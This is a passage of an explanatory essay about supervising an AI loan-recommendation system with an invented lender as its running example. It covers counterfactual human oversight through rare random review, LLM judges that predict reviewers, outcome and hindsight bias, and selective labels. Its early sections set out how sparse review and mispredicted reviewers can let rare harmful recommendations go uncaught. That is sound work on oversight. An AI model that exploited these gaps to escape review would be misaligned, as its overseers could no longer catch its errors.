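Christiano accepts that weaker systems may need regular consultation to predict well, though many similar systems can share the results. A supplier with 1,000 lenders of this size would collect 100 verdicts a month even with a 0.001% chance of review, if the lenders all wanted the same things. Another reason he gives for not cutting the probability to zero is that a person who reviews one case in a century may forget what she is supposed to do.

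### Where the argument is weak

Christiano claims that with a strong predictor, any failure must come either from a wrong prediction or from something that would also have gone wrong under real human oversight. Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), a summary of his research grant, notes that the AI may mispredict the person and that the person may be unable to understand the cases without help.

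Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), an AI safety researcher, largely accepts the claim but expects predictions to fail where they matter most. He imagines ten barrels that a person can look into but an AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, but the AI predicts "red", which is reasonable given what it has seen but obviously wrong to the person. For the lender, the tenth barrel might be a new kind of employment contract that looks like a steady job in the data but that any credit analyst would recognise as precarious. Yudkowsky thinks such cases are the reason to keep humans actually in the loop.

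He also worries that small mispredictions could add up. Suppose a reviewer would raise an important objection in about one of every 100 cases. The best single guess for any one case is that she won't object, but a system that always guesses this will miss every objection. It would help to predict a 1% chance of an objection and weigh it by how serious the objection would be. That would not fully account for a real reviewer's memory of earlier files. She might object to the hundredth refusal in the same district because of the previous 99, while a simulated reviewer who sees one file at a time has no reason to.

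Rare disasters are even harder to catch through random review. If the AI makes a ruinous recommendation once in 100,000 cases, the lender will suffer one about every ten months, but a 1% random sample will include one only about every 83 years. The lender will notice the disaster without the review, but random review can't prevent the first one, so it suits only low-stakes decisions unless someone adds a separate check for catastrophes.

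The reviewers may be wrong too. In Utah, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended, and a second physician looked at the cases where the first asked for more information. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. This implies that the second physician overruled the first about two-thirds of the time, so a model trained on the first physicians' verdicts would learn to be much too cautious. But the 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor, because a second review that happens only after an objection can only raise the approval rate. A second physician would also have to review a random sample of the approvals to measure how often physicians wrongly approve. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although Utah has started an independent review.

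More time may reduce such mistakes. Christiano proposes a way to check whether the AI has learned the considered judgement or the hasty one. The lender could record what the officer and the AI each said about a file, then have a panel study the same file for a week. If the AI predicts the panel's conclusion better than the officer does, there is much less reason to let her overrule it.

Reviewing only a fraction of cases also slows learning. Regret, the model's total shortfall against the best fixed alternative, measures this effect. If the coin selects a fraction x of the T recommendations, the regret on reviewed cases is on average x times the total. With prompt feedback, the standard bound on regret for the xT reviewed cases is about ρ√(xT), where ρ is the largest possible loss from one decision. Dividing by x gives a bound of about ρ√(T/x) on the total. This bound is 10 times as large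 when people review 1% of cases as when they review all of them, and about 316 times as large when they review 0.001%.

For this lender, though, the year's delay accounts for most of the bound. When results arrive k recommendations late, only about xk reviewed cases are awaiting results at once, and the same calculation gives a bound of roughly ρ√(T(k + 1/x)). With k at 120,000, reviewing 1% of cases adds only 100 to the term in brackets. Reviewing just 0.001% adds 100,000, which raises the bound by about a third. These are worst-case figures, and extra reviews would help more than this if a lender's applicants hardly changed from year to year. Still, a lender worried about sudden changes should probably try to get results sooner before it hires more reviewers.

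### Predicting reviewers in practice

Researchers have recently tested many AI systems that predict a human reviewer's verdict. Usually one language model grades another's answers, and people grade a sample to check the predictions. Unlike Christiano's predictor, these systems are mostly used to measure quality, not to make the decision.

Choi and colleagues calculated when such a judge saves human work. Let s be the share of good answers that the judge passes, a the share of bad answers that it passes, and q the share of all answers that it passes. The true share of good answers is then (q − a)/(s − a). But people have to label cases to estimate s and a, and small mistakes in those estimates can change the result a lot. Suppose 96% of the lender's recommendations are good, and an AI judge passes 95% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. It passes 92.8% overall, and the formula correctly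 gives 96%. If the lender estimates s as 93% instead of 95%, the formula gives 99.6%, which misses nine-tenths of the errors.

The lender would need about four and a half times as many human verdicts to calibrate this judge as to get the same precision from a plain random sample, according to Choi and colleagues' formula. In their own tests, only 6 of 56 pairings of a judge with a model on text questions needed fewer human labels than random review, and none did on questions with images. One judge that was right 84% of the time still needed four times as many labels as random review. The questions were multiple-choice with known answers, and the calculation left out the work of finding enough good and bad examples, so any reduction in human work could be even smaller in practice.

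*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which audits AI judges of occupational tasks, added the judges' predictions to the human sample. When the predictions were weighted by how useful the judge was, the spread of the estimates was between 0.96 and 1.02 times that of the human sample alone. Relying fully on weak judges made it up to 1.8 times as wide. The study also found that predicting the average human rating for every case gets the overall average nearly right. An AI may therefore predict the right number of objections but be unable to predict which loans the reviewer would object to.

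Another option is to combine several judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) weights each judge by its record on cases with known labels, using the logarithm of (correct verdicts + 1)/(wrong verdicts + 1). A judge with 90 correct out of 100 gets a weight of 2.1, one with 9 out of 10 gets 1.6, and one with 5 out of 10 gets zero. The method adds the weights of the judges who support a verdict, subtracts the weights of those who oppose it, and converts the result into a probability. This treats the judges' mistakes as independent, which is risky if they all learned from similar data and overlook the same redundancy notices.

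Human reviewers disagree with one another, so a predictor can't match all of them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The average kappa between its human raters was 0.801, and the paper calls an AI judge human-like if the judge's score is within one standard deviation of that average. A judge that passes this test could still share the raters' mistakes.

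*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes models that predict whether an AI judge's score on a given case will be close to a human expert's. The lender could use such a model to send its reviewer the files where the two scores are least likely to be close. She would still need a random sample of the other files, because the model can also make wrong predictions with high confidence.

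## Judging a recommendation once its outcome is known

A reviewer can usually find out how a loan turned out, which the officer who approved it could not. People tend to judge past decisions poorly when they know the outcome, even if they know they should ignore it. A lender can reduce this effect, but it has to start on the day of the recommendation, a year before the review.

### What to write down before the outcome

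For each application, the lender should keep:

- The inputs, as a copy and not as a link to the borrower's current record. If a clerk updates the "employer" field when the borrower loses his job in month five, a reviewer who follows the link will think the AI approved a loan to an unemployed man.
- The recommendation and its stated probability, such as "approve, 5% risk of default". The word "approve" alone gives the reviewer nothing to compare the number of defaults with.
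- The alternatives. At a 12% risk, a $2,000 loan earns the lender about $31 on average. A $1,000 loan would halve both the interest and the possible loss, and if the smaller repayments cut the risk to 6%, it would earn about $68. A reviewer who compares the $2,000 loan only with a refusal will miss the better option.
- The officer's decision and her reasons, in her own words.
- The date on which the lender will measure the outcome, and the measure it will use. A borrower who falls 90 days behind in spring and catches up by December might count as a defaulter under one definition and as repaid under another. Anyone who picks the definition afterwards will know which one flatters the model.

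The officer can't reliably recall her reasons a year later. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 experiment in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people how a series of events had ended, then asked what probability they, or others, would have given that ending without knowing it. The people who had been told the ending gave it a higher probability than people who hadn't. Because of this hindsight bias, an officer whose borrower has defaulted may sincerely remember doubts she never had.

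### Scoring many recommendations together

With these records, the lender can test the AI's probabilities without anyone judging individual files. Suppose the AI gives each of 6,000 loans a 5% chance of default. If its estimates are right, about 300 of the loans will default, though chance will typically move that number by about 17 in either direction. An AI is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed rates.

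The Brier score summarizes the same records in one number. For each loan, the lender subtracts the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for repayment) from the stated probability of default and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares over all the loans. Lower is better, and zero is perfect.

1. Each of the 300 defaults adds (0.05 − 1)², or 0.9025, which makes 270.75 in total.
2. Each of the 5,700 repaid loans adds 0.05², or 0.0025, which makes 14.25 in total.
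3. The sum is 285, and dividing by 6,000 gives a Brier score of 0.0475.

The advice to approve these 6,000 loans was sound, because at a 5% risk the average loan earns the lender $153, or about $918,000 in total. But a reviewer who read only the 300 defaults would see an average score of 0.9025, far worse than the 0.25 that an AI with no information would get by answering "50%" every time. If the lender reacted to the defaults by refusing everyone with a 5% rating, it would give up the entire $918,000 to avoid losses of $450,000.

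A Brier score is hard to interpret on its own. An AI that gave every applicant a 0% risk would score 0.05, only slightly worse than the 0.0475 from predicting 5%. A year with more defaults also raises the score, even if the AI's probabilities are correct. For a group of loans with the same predicted probability f and an actual default rate o, the score is (f − o)² + o(1 − o). The first part measures poor calibration, and the second measures how uncertain the outcomes were. If 540 of the 6,000 borrowers default instead of 300, the score rises to 0.0835, but only 0.0016 of that comes from predicting 5% when the true rate was 9%. An AI that had correctly predicted 9% would have scored 0.0819. The lender should therefore compare two models on the same loans and look at the gap between f and o separately.

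The first part of the formula also explains why forecasters like this score. If the AI estimates the risk at 5%, its expected score under that estimate is best when it reports 5%, so neither exaggerating nor hedging would improve it.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful advice. Suppose a second AI gives 5,000 of the same 6,000 applicants a 2% risk of default and the other 1,000 a 20% risk. If 100 borrowers default in the first group and 200 in the second, both AIs are perfectly calibrated. The second AI scores 0.043, only 0.0045 better than the first, but it lets the lender refuse 1,000 loans that lose $108 each on average, which raises profit by $108,000.

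Both tests need a stated probability and many outcomes, and applicants the lender refused have no repayment outcome to count. Neither test works on a single file, which a person still has to read.

### What one outcome can tell a reviewer

Before opening the file, the reviewer can treat a default as a clue that something was wrong with the advice. In the earlier example, a default raises the chance from 1% to about 5% that the AI overlooked a redundancy notice. Baron and Hershey point out that governments don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. But if the file holds everything the AI and the officer had, the reviewer should, after reading it, rate the recommendation the same whether or not the borrower repaid.

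The lender can also learn something about the next loan from an outcome, though usually not much. In Baron and Hershey's comparison with a deck of cards, someone who knows the deck is ordinary and puts each card back learns nothing about it from a draw. The lender is in nearly the same position if it has 6,000 similar loans on record, because one more loan that defaults raises the observed default rate from 5% to less than 5.02%. If it had made only ten loans to taxi drivers, one more default would matter a good deal.

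The outcome can be evidence only about probabilities. It doesn't show how the lender should weigh losing $1,500 against earning $240 in interest, so a reviewer who decides after a default that the lender was too willing to take risks is relying on her own preferences.

### Experiments on outcome bias

Baron and Hershey tested for outcome bias by stating the odds in each case, so the decision-maker had no private knowledge that the outcome could reveal.

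In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 medical cases and rated each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite inexcusable). A rating of 0 meant that the decision and its opposite were equally good, and 1 meant that the decision was correct but the opposite would have been reasonable too. In one case, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Each student read two versions of this case, far apart in the sequence, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died from it. The average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death.

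Across all matched cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70. Students gave the successful version a higher rating in 44% of pairs, a lower one in 9%, and the same one in 46%. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the experiment probably understates the effect.

The researchers asked the last eight students whether they should consider outcomes. Seven said no, but the ratings of those seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight said outcomes hadn't influenced them, yet each of the four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

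Baron and Hershey's later experiments make it less plausible that the students suspected the physician of knowing more than the case description said, or blamed him for a botched operation. In one, 40 people used a scale from −30 to 30 to rate choices between gambles on a fair roulette wheel. When someone turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average, the average rating was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

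The raters also considered how the rejected option would have turned out. They gave a person who took the certain $200 an average rating of 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. A manager may similarly think less of a loan officer's decision to refuse an applicant after hearing that the applicant later repaid another lender in full.

Outcome bias also affects whom people trust with the next decision. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the composition of the other. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Of the 29 students who read that both draws won, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. Of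 the 29 who read that both draws lost, three became more willing and 12 less. But the losing classmate had made the better decision, because a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to switch and a red card is a reason to stay. A lender that drops a well-calibrated model after an unlucky quarter makes much the same mistake.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) repeated the bypass case while building *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset of survey answers from 2,058 Americans. Each participant read only one version. The average rating was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. When the same people answered again about four weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04.

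The two versions also stated different risks. Participants who read about the success learned that 8% of patients die from the operation, while those who read about the death learned that 2% do. People therefore gave a lower rating to the decision to perform the safer operation. Because the risk and the outcome changed together, the gap of 0.78 doesn't measure outcome bias alone. The lower risk should have raised the ratings after a death, so the true effect is probably larger, though how much larger depends on how closely people read the percentages.

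The researchers also had a language model imitate each participant, based on that person's other answers. These simulated participants all approved of the operation, and their ratings didn't differ significantly between the two versions. This doesn't show that an AI reviewer would be free of outcome bias, because the simulated participants approved of medical treatment in general. Only 4% of them refused a risky vaccine in another question, compared with about 45% of the real participants. A reviewer who approves of everything would show no outcome bias, but wouldn't be useful to the lender.

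### Hindsight bias in expert reviewers

Professional experience doesn't seem to remove these effects. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) asked 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners to rate the care in four written cases, chosen so that the care ranged from excellent to poor. Each physician was randomly assigned to learn that the patient did well, that the patient did badly, or nothing about the outcome. The physicians also estimated how likely a bad outcome had been.

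| Case, and the quality of care the researchers intended | What physicians judged | After a bad outcome | Outcome withheld | After a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | Care was adequate | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| | Chance of a bad outcome | 32% | 15% | 20% |
| Trauma (below average) | Care was adequate | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| | Chance of a bad outcome | 44% | 32% | 32% |
| Chest pain (poor) | Care was adequate | 5% | 8% | 24% |
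| | Chance of a bad outcome | 62% | 49% | 38% |

When the outcome was withheld, 84% of physicians approved of the care for abdominal pain and 8% approved of the care for chest pain, so they could easily tell good care from poor. The gap was much smaller when the good care ended badly and the poor care ended well, with 44% approving of the good care and 24% of the poor care.

The chest pain case also shows that outcome bias can hide mistakes. A bad outcome barely lowered the rating, which was already near the bottom, but a good outcome tripled approval.

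Unlike Baron and Hershey, Plaum and colleagues didn't tell participants the odds. A physician who now believes the bad outcome had a 32% chance rather than 15% has some reason to think less of the care. The lower ratings may therefore come partly from hindsight bias about the odds and partly from outcome bias, and this design can't separate them. The distinction may matter little to a hospital, since the physician being reviewed gets an unfair rating either way.

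In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the outcome had no significant effect on the ratings or the estimated odds. The researchers suggest this was because every physician recognised the bad outcome as rare. Reviews of very clear cases may therefore be less biased by the outcome. The participants had almost 14 years of clinical experience on average, and the number of years made no difference.

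Hindsight can also change what an expert sees in the evidence. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites a 1993 study in which radiologists reviewed earlier mammograms of women whose breast cancer was later found by mammogram. They saw signs of cancer in 41% of cases when they didn't know the diagnosis, and in 75% when they knew what the later images had shown.

A reviewer who knows that a borrower lost his job may look for a sign of it in his bank statement and find that his salary arrived four days late in March. She will then wonder how the AI could have missed it. But late salaries are common, and she would probably have ignored this one if he had repaid the loan.

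Brady quotes a Wisconsin appeals court ruling that suggests a fairer test. The court held that negligence depends on whether the radiologist used the skill and care of a reasonable physician, and that even a diligent radiologist will sometimes miss an abnormality that looks clear in retrospect. Under this test, the lender would ask how carefully the AI or the officer examined the statement. A lender that wants to improve its model may still want to know about signs that a reasonable officer would have missed.

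### Blame when a doctor follows or rejects an AI

A human decision-maker may also face blame for how she treated the AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how potential American jurors would assign this blame. They recruited about 2,000 adults in 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356, after excluding most of the others for failing comprehension checks.

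Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to advise on chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The physician either followed the advice or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies less liability.

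Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries consist of laypeople.

| The AI's advice and the physician's response | US adults, Tobia and colleagues | US adults, Tacconelli and colleagues | German adults | German physicians |
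|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The published text gives 60.07 for German physicians when the doctor accepted the unusual dose, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. The reported confidence intervals fit 6.07.)

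All four groups gave their lowest average rating to the physician who rejected the AI's standard advice and gave an unusual dose. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, physicians who accepted the advice and those who rejected it got similar ratings. Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage physicians from following unconventional AI advice, but these results suggest that rejecting such advice offers little protection.

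Tacconelli and colleagues call the American result a successful replication. The four ratings came in the same order, but the advantage of accepting standard advice over rejecting it fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. The German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople, but they all came from four academic hospitals and were too few to establish finer differences.

These experiments measure how people assign liability after harm. Because the patient is harmed in every version, they can't isolate outcome bias, which is how much the harm itself lowered the ratings. Researchers would need versions in which she recovers to measure that. Participants also read a short text about a single cancer case, without the competing experts and deliberation of a real trial.

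The ratings don't necessarily show a bias in favour of AI, either. The AI's advice was part of what the physician knew, and if the tool has a good record, ignoring it without a strong reason is a worse decision. However, Tobia and colleagues note that participants were more forgiving of a physician who accepted advice that proved harmful than of one who rejected advice that would have been right for the patient.

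If the lender's reviewers think in the same way, a loan officer whose decision turns out to be wrong can expect more blame if she overrode ordinary-looking advice than if she followed it. This gives her a reason to agree with the AI, whatever she thinks of the applicant. The reviewer could then learn little from her decisions about whether the advice had seemed sensible at the time, which is another reason to ask her for an independent risk estimate before she sees the recommendation.

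### Judging first with the outcome hidden

Since people can't reliably ignore an outcome they know, the safest approach is to hide it until they have judged the recommendation. The lender could do this as follows.

1. A colleague who won't judge the files prepares them. She removes everything dated after the decision and mixes defaulted loans with repaid ones.
2. The reviewer reads the application without the AI's recommendation and writes down her own estimate of the risk.
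3. She then sees the recommendation, the alternatives and the officer's reasons. She rates the recommendation from −3 to 3 and explains her rating, and the software locks her answers.
4. The colleague reveals the outcome.
5. The reviewer gives a second estimate and a second rating, and records what changed and why.

The mixing in step 1 is essential because if the lender sends out only defaulted loans, the reviewer knows how each one ended before she opens it. Small traces, such as a file name that includes the collections department, can also reveal the outcome.

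Suppose the reviewer rates the AI's recommendations to make 200 loans, of which 100 defaulted and 100 were repaid. Before learning the outcomes, the reviewer gives the recommendations an average rating of 1.0 for the loans that defaulted and 1.3 for those that were repaid. This difference of 0.3 could be real, because bad advice should lead to more defaults. After the reviewer learns the outcomes, the averages change to 0.4 and 1.5. The difference is now 1.1, and knowing the outcomes accounts for the added 0.8. The lender should use the first ratings to judge the AI and the officer, and read the explanations in step 5 for anything the outcome revealed.

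One acceptable explanation would be that the default revealed a gap in the record. If the collections department learns that the borrower had told the officer by phone about his redundancy, the reviewer should change her rating, because the officer knew something that wasn't in the file. The explanation "I should have noticed the late salary" is more doubtful. The lender can test this by giving the original file to several other reviewers who don't know the outcome. If one in ten notices the late salary and thinks it important, it was a weak signal. If eight in ten do, the first reviewer and whoever approved the loan were probably careless.

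The evidence for hiding outcomes is indirect but fairly strong. The Dutch physicians separated good care from poor care best when they didn't know what had happened to the patient, and the radiologists' two readings differed by 34 percentage points. Asking people to be careful looks much less promising. Most of Baron and Hershey's students already agreed that outcomes were irrelevant. Brady reports that de-biasing procedures failed to reduce diagnostic errors in other medical specialties, though those procedures targeted the original diagnosis and not a later review. Baron and Hershey recommend re-analysing a bad outcome from the decision-maker's point of view at the time, but they didn't test whether this works for someone who already knows the result.

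None of these studies followed an organisation that hid outcomes to see whether its later decisions improved. Fairer ratings should lead to better corrections, but the lender would partly be assuming this.

Reviewers can also be inconsistent even when the outcome is hidden. Brady describes a 2010 study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced radiologists reinterpreted 60 abdominal and pelvic scans without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with their colleagues' earlier reports in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%. A loan reviewer may likewise change her second rating because she read the file on a different day. To measure this, the lender could have her rate some files twice without ever telling her the outcome. If those ratings move by half a point on average, a half-point shift after she learns of a default is little evidence that the default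 changed her judgment.

The second rating can also lead the lender to underestimate the outcome's influence, because a reviewer who has just written down "2" may stick to it out of pride, as the students did when they remembered their answers. The lender would get a better measure by showing the outcome to half of its reviewers from the start and hiding it from the rest, as Plaum and colleagues did. But it shouldn't use the ratings from reviewers who know the outcome to judge anyone, so it would make sense to do this only occasionally.

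Some reviewers can't avoid knowing the outcome. A loan officer who reviews her own loans, for example, will remember which borrowers stopped paying. Baron and Hershey suspect from related experiments that people who judge their own decisions take credit or blame for luck, and become smug or reproach themselves, though they didn't test this. In her case, the lender has to rely on the reasons she wrote down at the time or give the file to somebody else.

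The strongest argument against hiding outcomes permanently is that people need them to learn. A radiologist who knows where a tumour later appeared can go back to the old mammogram and learn what an early tumour looks like. A credit analyst might discover that late salaries predict defaults, if she checks how often they also occur among borrowers who repaid. Showing outcomes to raters can also help when their judgements will train a model. If the lender reveals the outcome only after the reviewer has locked her first rating, it gets a rating made without hindsight and she can still learn from the outcome.

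## Outcomes that are never observed

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. If the invented lender approves 6,000 of a month's 10,000 applications and 300 of those borrowers default, it will know within about a year. It will never know how many of the 4,000 people it refused would have repaid. Its reviewers can use outcomes to find wrong approvals, but a wrong refusal leaves no outcome behind. ("Wrong" here means only that the loan would have gone the other way, even if the decision was reasonable at the time.)

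### Selective labels

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this kind of missing data in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which of them anyone sees. In their bail example, a court finds out whether a defendant returns for his hearing only if the judge releases him. Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. If doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to test, their estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong for everyone else. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work on verification bias from 1983.

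Because the lender's officers sometimes overrule the AI, a month's applications might divide as follows.

| | Officer approves | Officer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends approval | 5,700, outcome known | 500, outcome unknown |
| AI recommends refusal | 300, outcome known | 3,500, outcome unknown |

Alexander D'Amour of Google DeepMind encountered this pattern as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. D'Amour (2025) recalls in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that he could easily check the AI when it would have refused loans the officers had approved, because the company had recorded the repayments. He had no such records to check it against when it would have approved applicants the officers had refused.

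The 300 applicants whose recommended refusals the officers overruled may differ from the 3,500 others the AI recommended refusing. An officer who overrules the AI often has a reason, such as a signed contract for a new job that the applicant brought to the interview, and the other applicants may have had nothing of the kind. So even if only 18 of the 300 borrowers default, that doesn't show that the AI was too cautious about the rest. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of judges in Harris County, Texas, found such reasons in the judges' written justifications. One judge granted a personal bond partly because the defendant had been in custody in another jurisdiction, which the court data didn't record. Other judges relied on details that came up only at the hearing.

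Selective labels also make excessive caution much harder to correct than excessive optimism. If the AI wrongly predicts that taxi drivers always repay, the lender will find out from their defaults within a year. If it wrongly predicts that they never repay, and the officers follow its advice, no taxi driver gets a loan, so there are no repayments to show the error. D'Amour points out that wrong approvals mostly hurt the lender, while wrong refusals mostly hurt the applicant. The lender therefore has less reason to look for wrong refusals, which are the errors it can't see.

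### When the decision changes the outcome

Sometimes the lender observes an outcome that its own action has changed. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls this an intervention effect and treats it separately from selective labels. The record shows what happened after the lender stepped in, which may differ from what would have happened otherwise.

Suppose an AI predicts that 100 existing borrowers each have a 40% chance of default. The lender halves their payments for six months, and only 15 of them default. A reviewer who compares 40% with 15% will conclude that the AI overestimated the risk, even though the prediction was correct and the help worked. If the developer then retrains the model on these results, it will rate such borrowers as fairly safe. The lender will stop helping them, and about 40 of the next 100 will default.

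A harmful recommendation can also make the forecast behind it come true. Suppose an AI estimates a group of loan applicants' default risk at 12% when it is really 6%, and recommends a higher interest rate to cover the difference. The larger payments cause more of them to default, raising the group's default rate to 12%. The forecast now matches the outcome, so neither a calibration check nor a Brier score will reveal that the AI's advice caused half of the defaults. For this reason, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that organisations should treat predictions in use as interventions and measure their effect on decisions and outcomes, not just their accuracy.

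To measure that effect, the lender needs to know how similar borrowers fare without the intervention. At a minimum, it should record what its staff did after each warning. If it can't help everyone at once, it could choose at random whom to help first and compare them with the borrowers still waiting. Choosing at random is harder to defend if the lender could have helped them all straight away.

### Comparing lenient and strict officers

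Officers differ in how readily they approve loans, and the lender can use those differences to learn about refused applicants. Suppose the lender assigns applications to officers at random. A strict officer approves 600 of her 1,000 applications, and 36 of those borrowers default. A lenient officer approves 800 of his 1,000, and 56 default.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use the lenient officer's records to test an algorithm in a method they call contraction.

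1. Start with the 800 loans that the lenient officer made, since the lender knows how they all ended.
2. Have the AI rank them by risk and remove the riskiest 200, which leaves as many loans as the strict officer made.
3. Count the defaults among the remaining 600. If there are 27, the AI has done better than the strict officer, who had 36 defaults at the same approval rate.

The method avoids guessing what refused applicants would have done, but it assumes the AI would also refuse the 200 people the lenient officer refused. If the AI would have approved some of them, the comparison leaves out those approvals, which nobody has tested.

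The same records can suggest how refused applicants would have behaved. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues did this for jailed defendants in a 2018 study, using the random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency. In the lender's case, the lenient officer made 200 more loans than the strict one and had 20 more defaults, which implies a 10% default rate among the extra borrowers. The lender breaks even at a default rate of about 14%, so the strict officer seems to be turning away applicants who would earn the lender $66 each on average.

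That calculation assumes that the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would approve, plus some others. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example where this kind of assumption fails badly. Three hypothetical judges each decide whether 1,000 people are liable, of whom 600 were negligent and 400 were careful. The harshest judge finds 590 people liable and the mildest finds 510. The difference is only 80 because the harshest judge finds 240 more of the negligent people liable but 160 fewer of the careful ones, as she is much better at telling them apart. If the lender's lenient officer is also worse at telling good applicants from bad, some of his 20 extra defaults come from approving bad applicants in place of good ones, and the 10% figure is too high.

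Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, consider the assumption particularly unlikely to hold when the variation comes from randomly assigned decision-makers. They show what random assignment can establish without that assumption. At least 56 of the lenient officer's 1,000 applicants would default if they got a loan, and at most 256 would, if everyone he refused would default. The strict officer's applicants are also a random group, so apart from chance the same range applies to them. Of the applicants she approved, 36 defaulted, so between 20 and 220 of the 400 she refused would have defaulted, or 5% to 55%. This range is informative, but the break-even rate lies well inside it.

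Neither version provides much information about people whom every officer refuses. The comparison also requires officers to make different decisions, and their decisions will differ less the more closely they all follow the AI.

### Using cases on which experts agree

Some loan applications look so poor that any experienced officer would refuse them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using officers' agreement in place of the missing outcomes. The lender would identify the kinds of application that officers consistently refuse, record them as defaults, and train the model on them together with the real outcomes of its loans.

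They argue that the usual corrections for unrepresentative data often can't solve the problem, even if the records contain everything the officers knew. These corrections typically give extra weight to approved loans that resemble the refused applications. If officers refuse every application of a certain kind, there are no approved loans of that kind to weight.

The method assumes that experts who agree are right. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested it in simulations, where the researchers knew every outcome but hid some of them from the model. The method performed best in all cases "except its failure mode". Some of the simulated experts shared a bias, which is the obvious danger for a lender. If all its officers distrust applicants from one district and their refusals are recorded as defaults, the model will learn the same prejudice. Officers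 who see the AI's recommendation before deciding may also agree only because they deferred to it, so the lender would have to look for agreement among judgements made without it.

### Putting bounds on the unknown rate

The lender can also treat the missing default rate as unknown and work out which values would change its decision. With no assumptions, the 4,000 refused applicants could include anywhere from zero to 4,000 defaulters, so the rate for all 10,000 applicants would lie between 3% and 43%, which is too wide to be useful.

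Rambachan and colleagues narrow the range by limiting how different refused applicants can be from approved ones with similar files. For example, 500 refused applicants might have files like those of borrowers who default 8% of the time. The lender believes that its officers can spot some problems that the files don't show, so it assumes that these applicants would default at between one and one-and-a-half times that rate, or 8% to 12%. That whole range is below the 14% break-even point, so the lender should have made the loans. If it allows for up to twice the rate, the range becomes 8% to 16%, which includes the break-even point, and the answer is unclear. This happens once the limit exceeds 1.75 times the rate, so the lender still has to judge whether its officers are perceptive enough to justify a limit that high.

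The researchers applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia from 2017 to 2019. The bank funded about a third of them, and 2% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Some applicants turned down the bank's offer, perhaps because a competitor made them a better one, so their outcomes are missing even though the bank approved them.

If unfunded applicants were no riskier than funded ones with similar files, the credit score would rank a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If they were up to one-and-a-half times as likely to default, the figure could be anywhere from 57.5% to 70.5%. If the bank funded only the safest third of applications, a score that allowed for unfunded applicants being up to twice as likely to default would reverse the decision on 10.1% of applications.

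A lender can sometimes tighten the range with another outcome it observes, such as whether a refused applicant defaults on a credit card. This works if card defaults are as informative about refused applicants as about approved ones, which isn't guaranteed. An applicant who couldn't repair her car without the loan may lose her job and then miss her card payments. The lender would take this as evidence that it was right to refuse her, even though the refusal caused the default.

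### Lending to a random few

The most direct way to learn whether refused applicants would have repaid is to lend to some of them. The lender could pick 200 of a month's recommended refusals at random, make the loans anyway, and wait a year. Unlike random selection for review, which only determines whose file somebody reads, this lottery affects who gets a loan.

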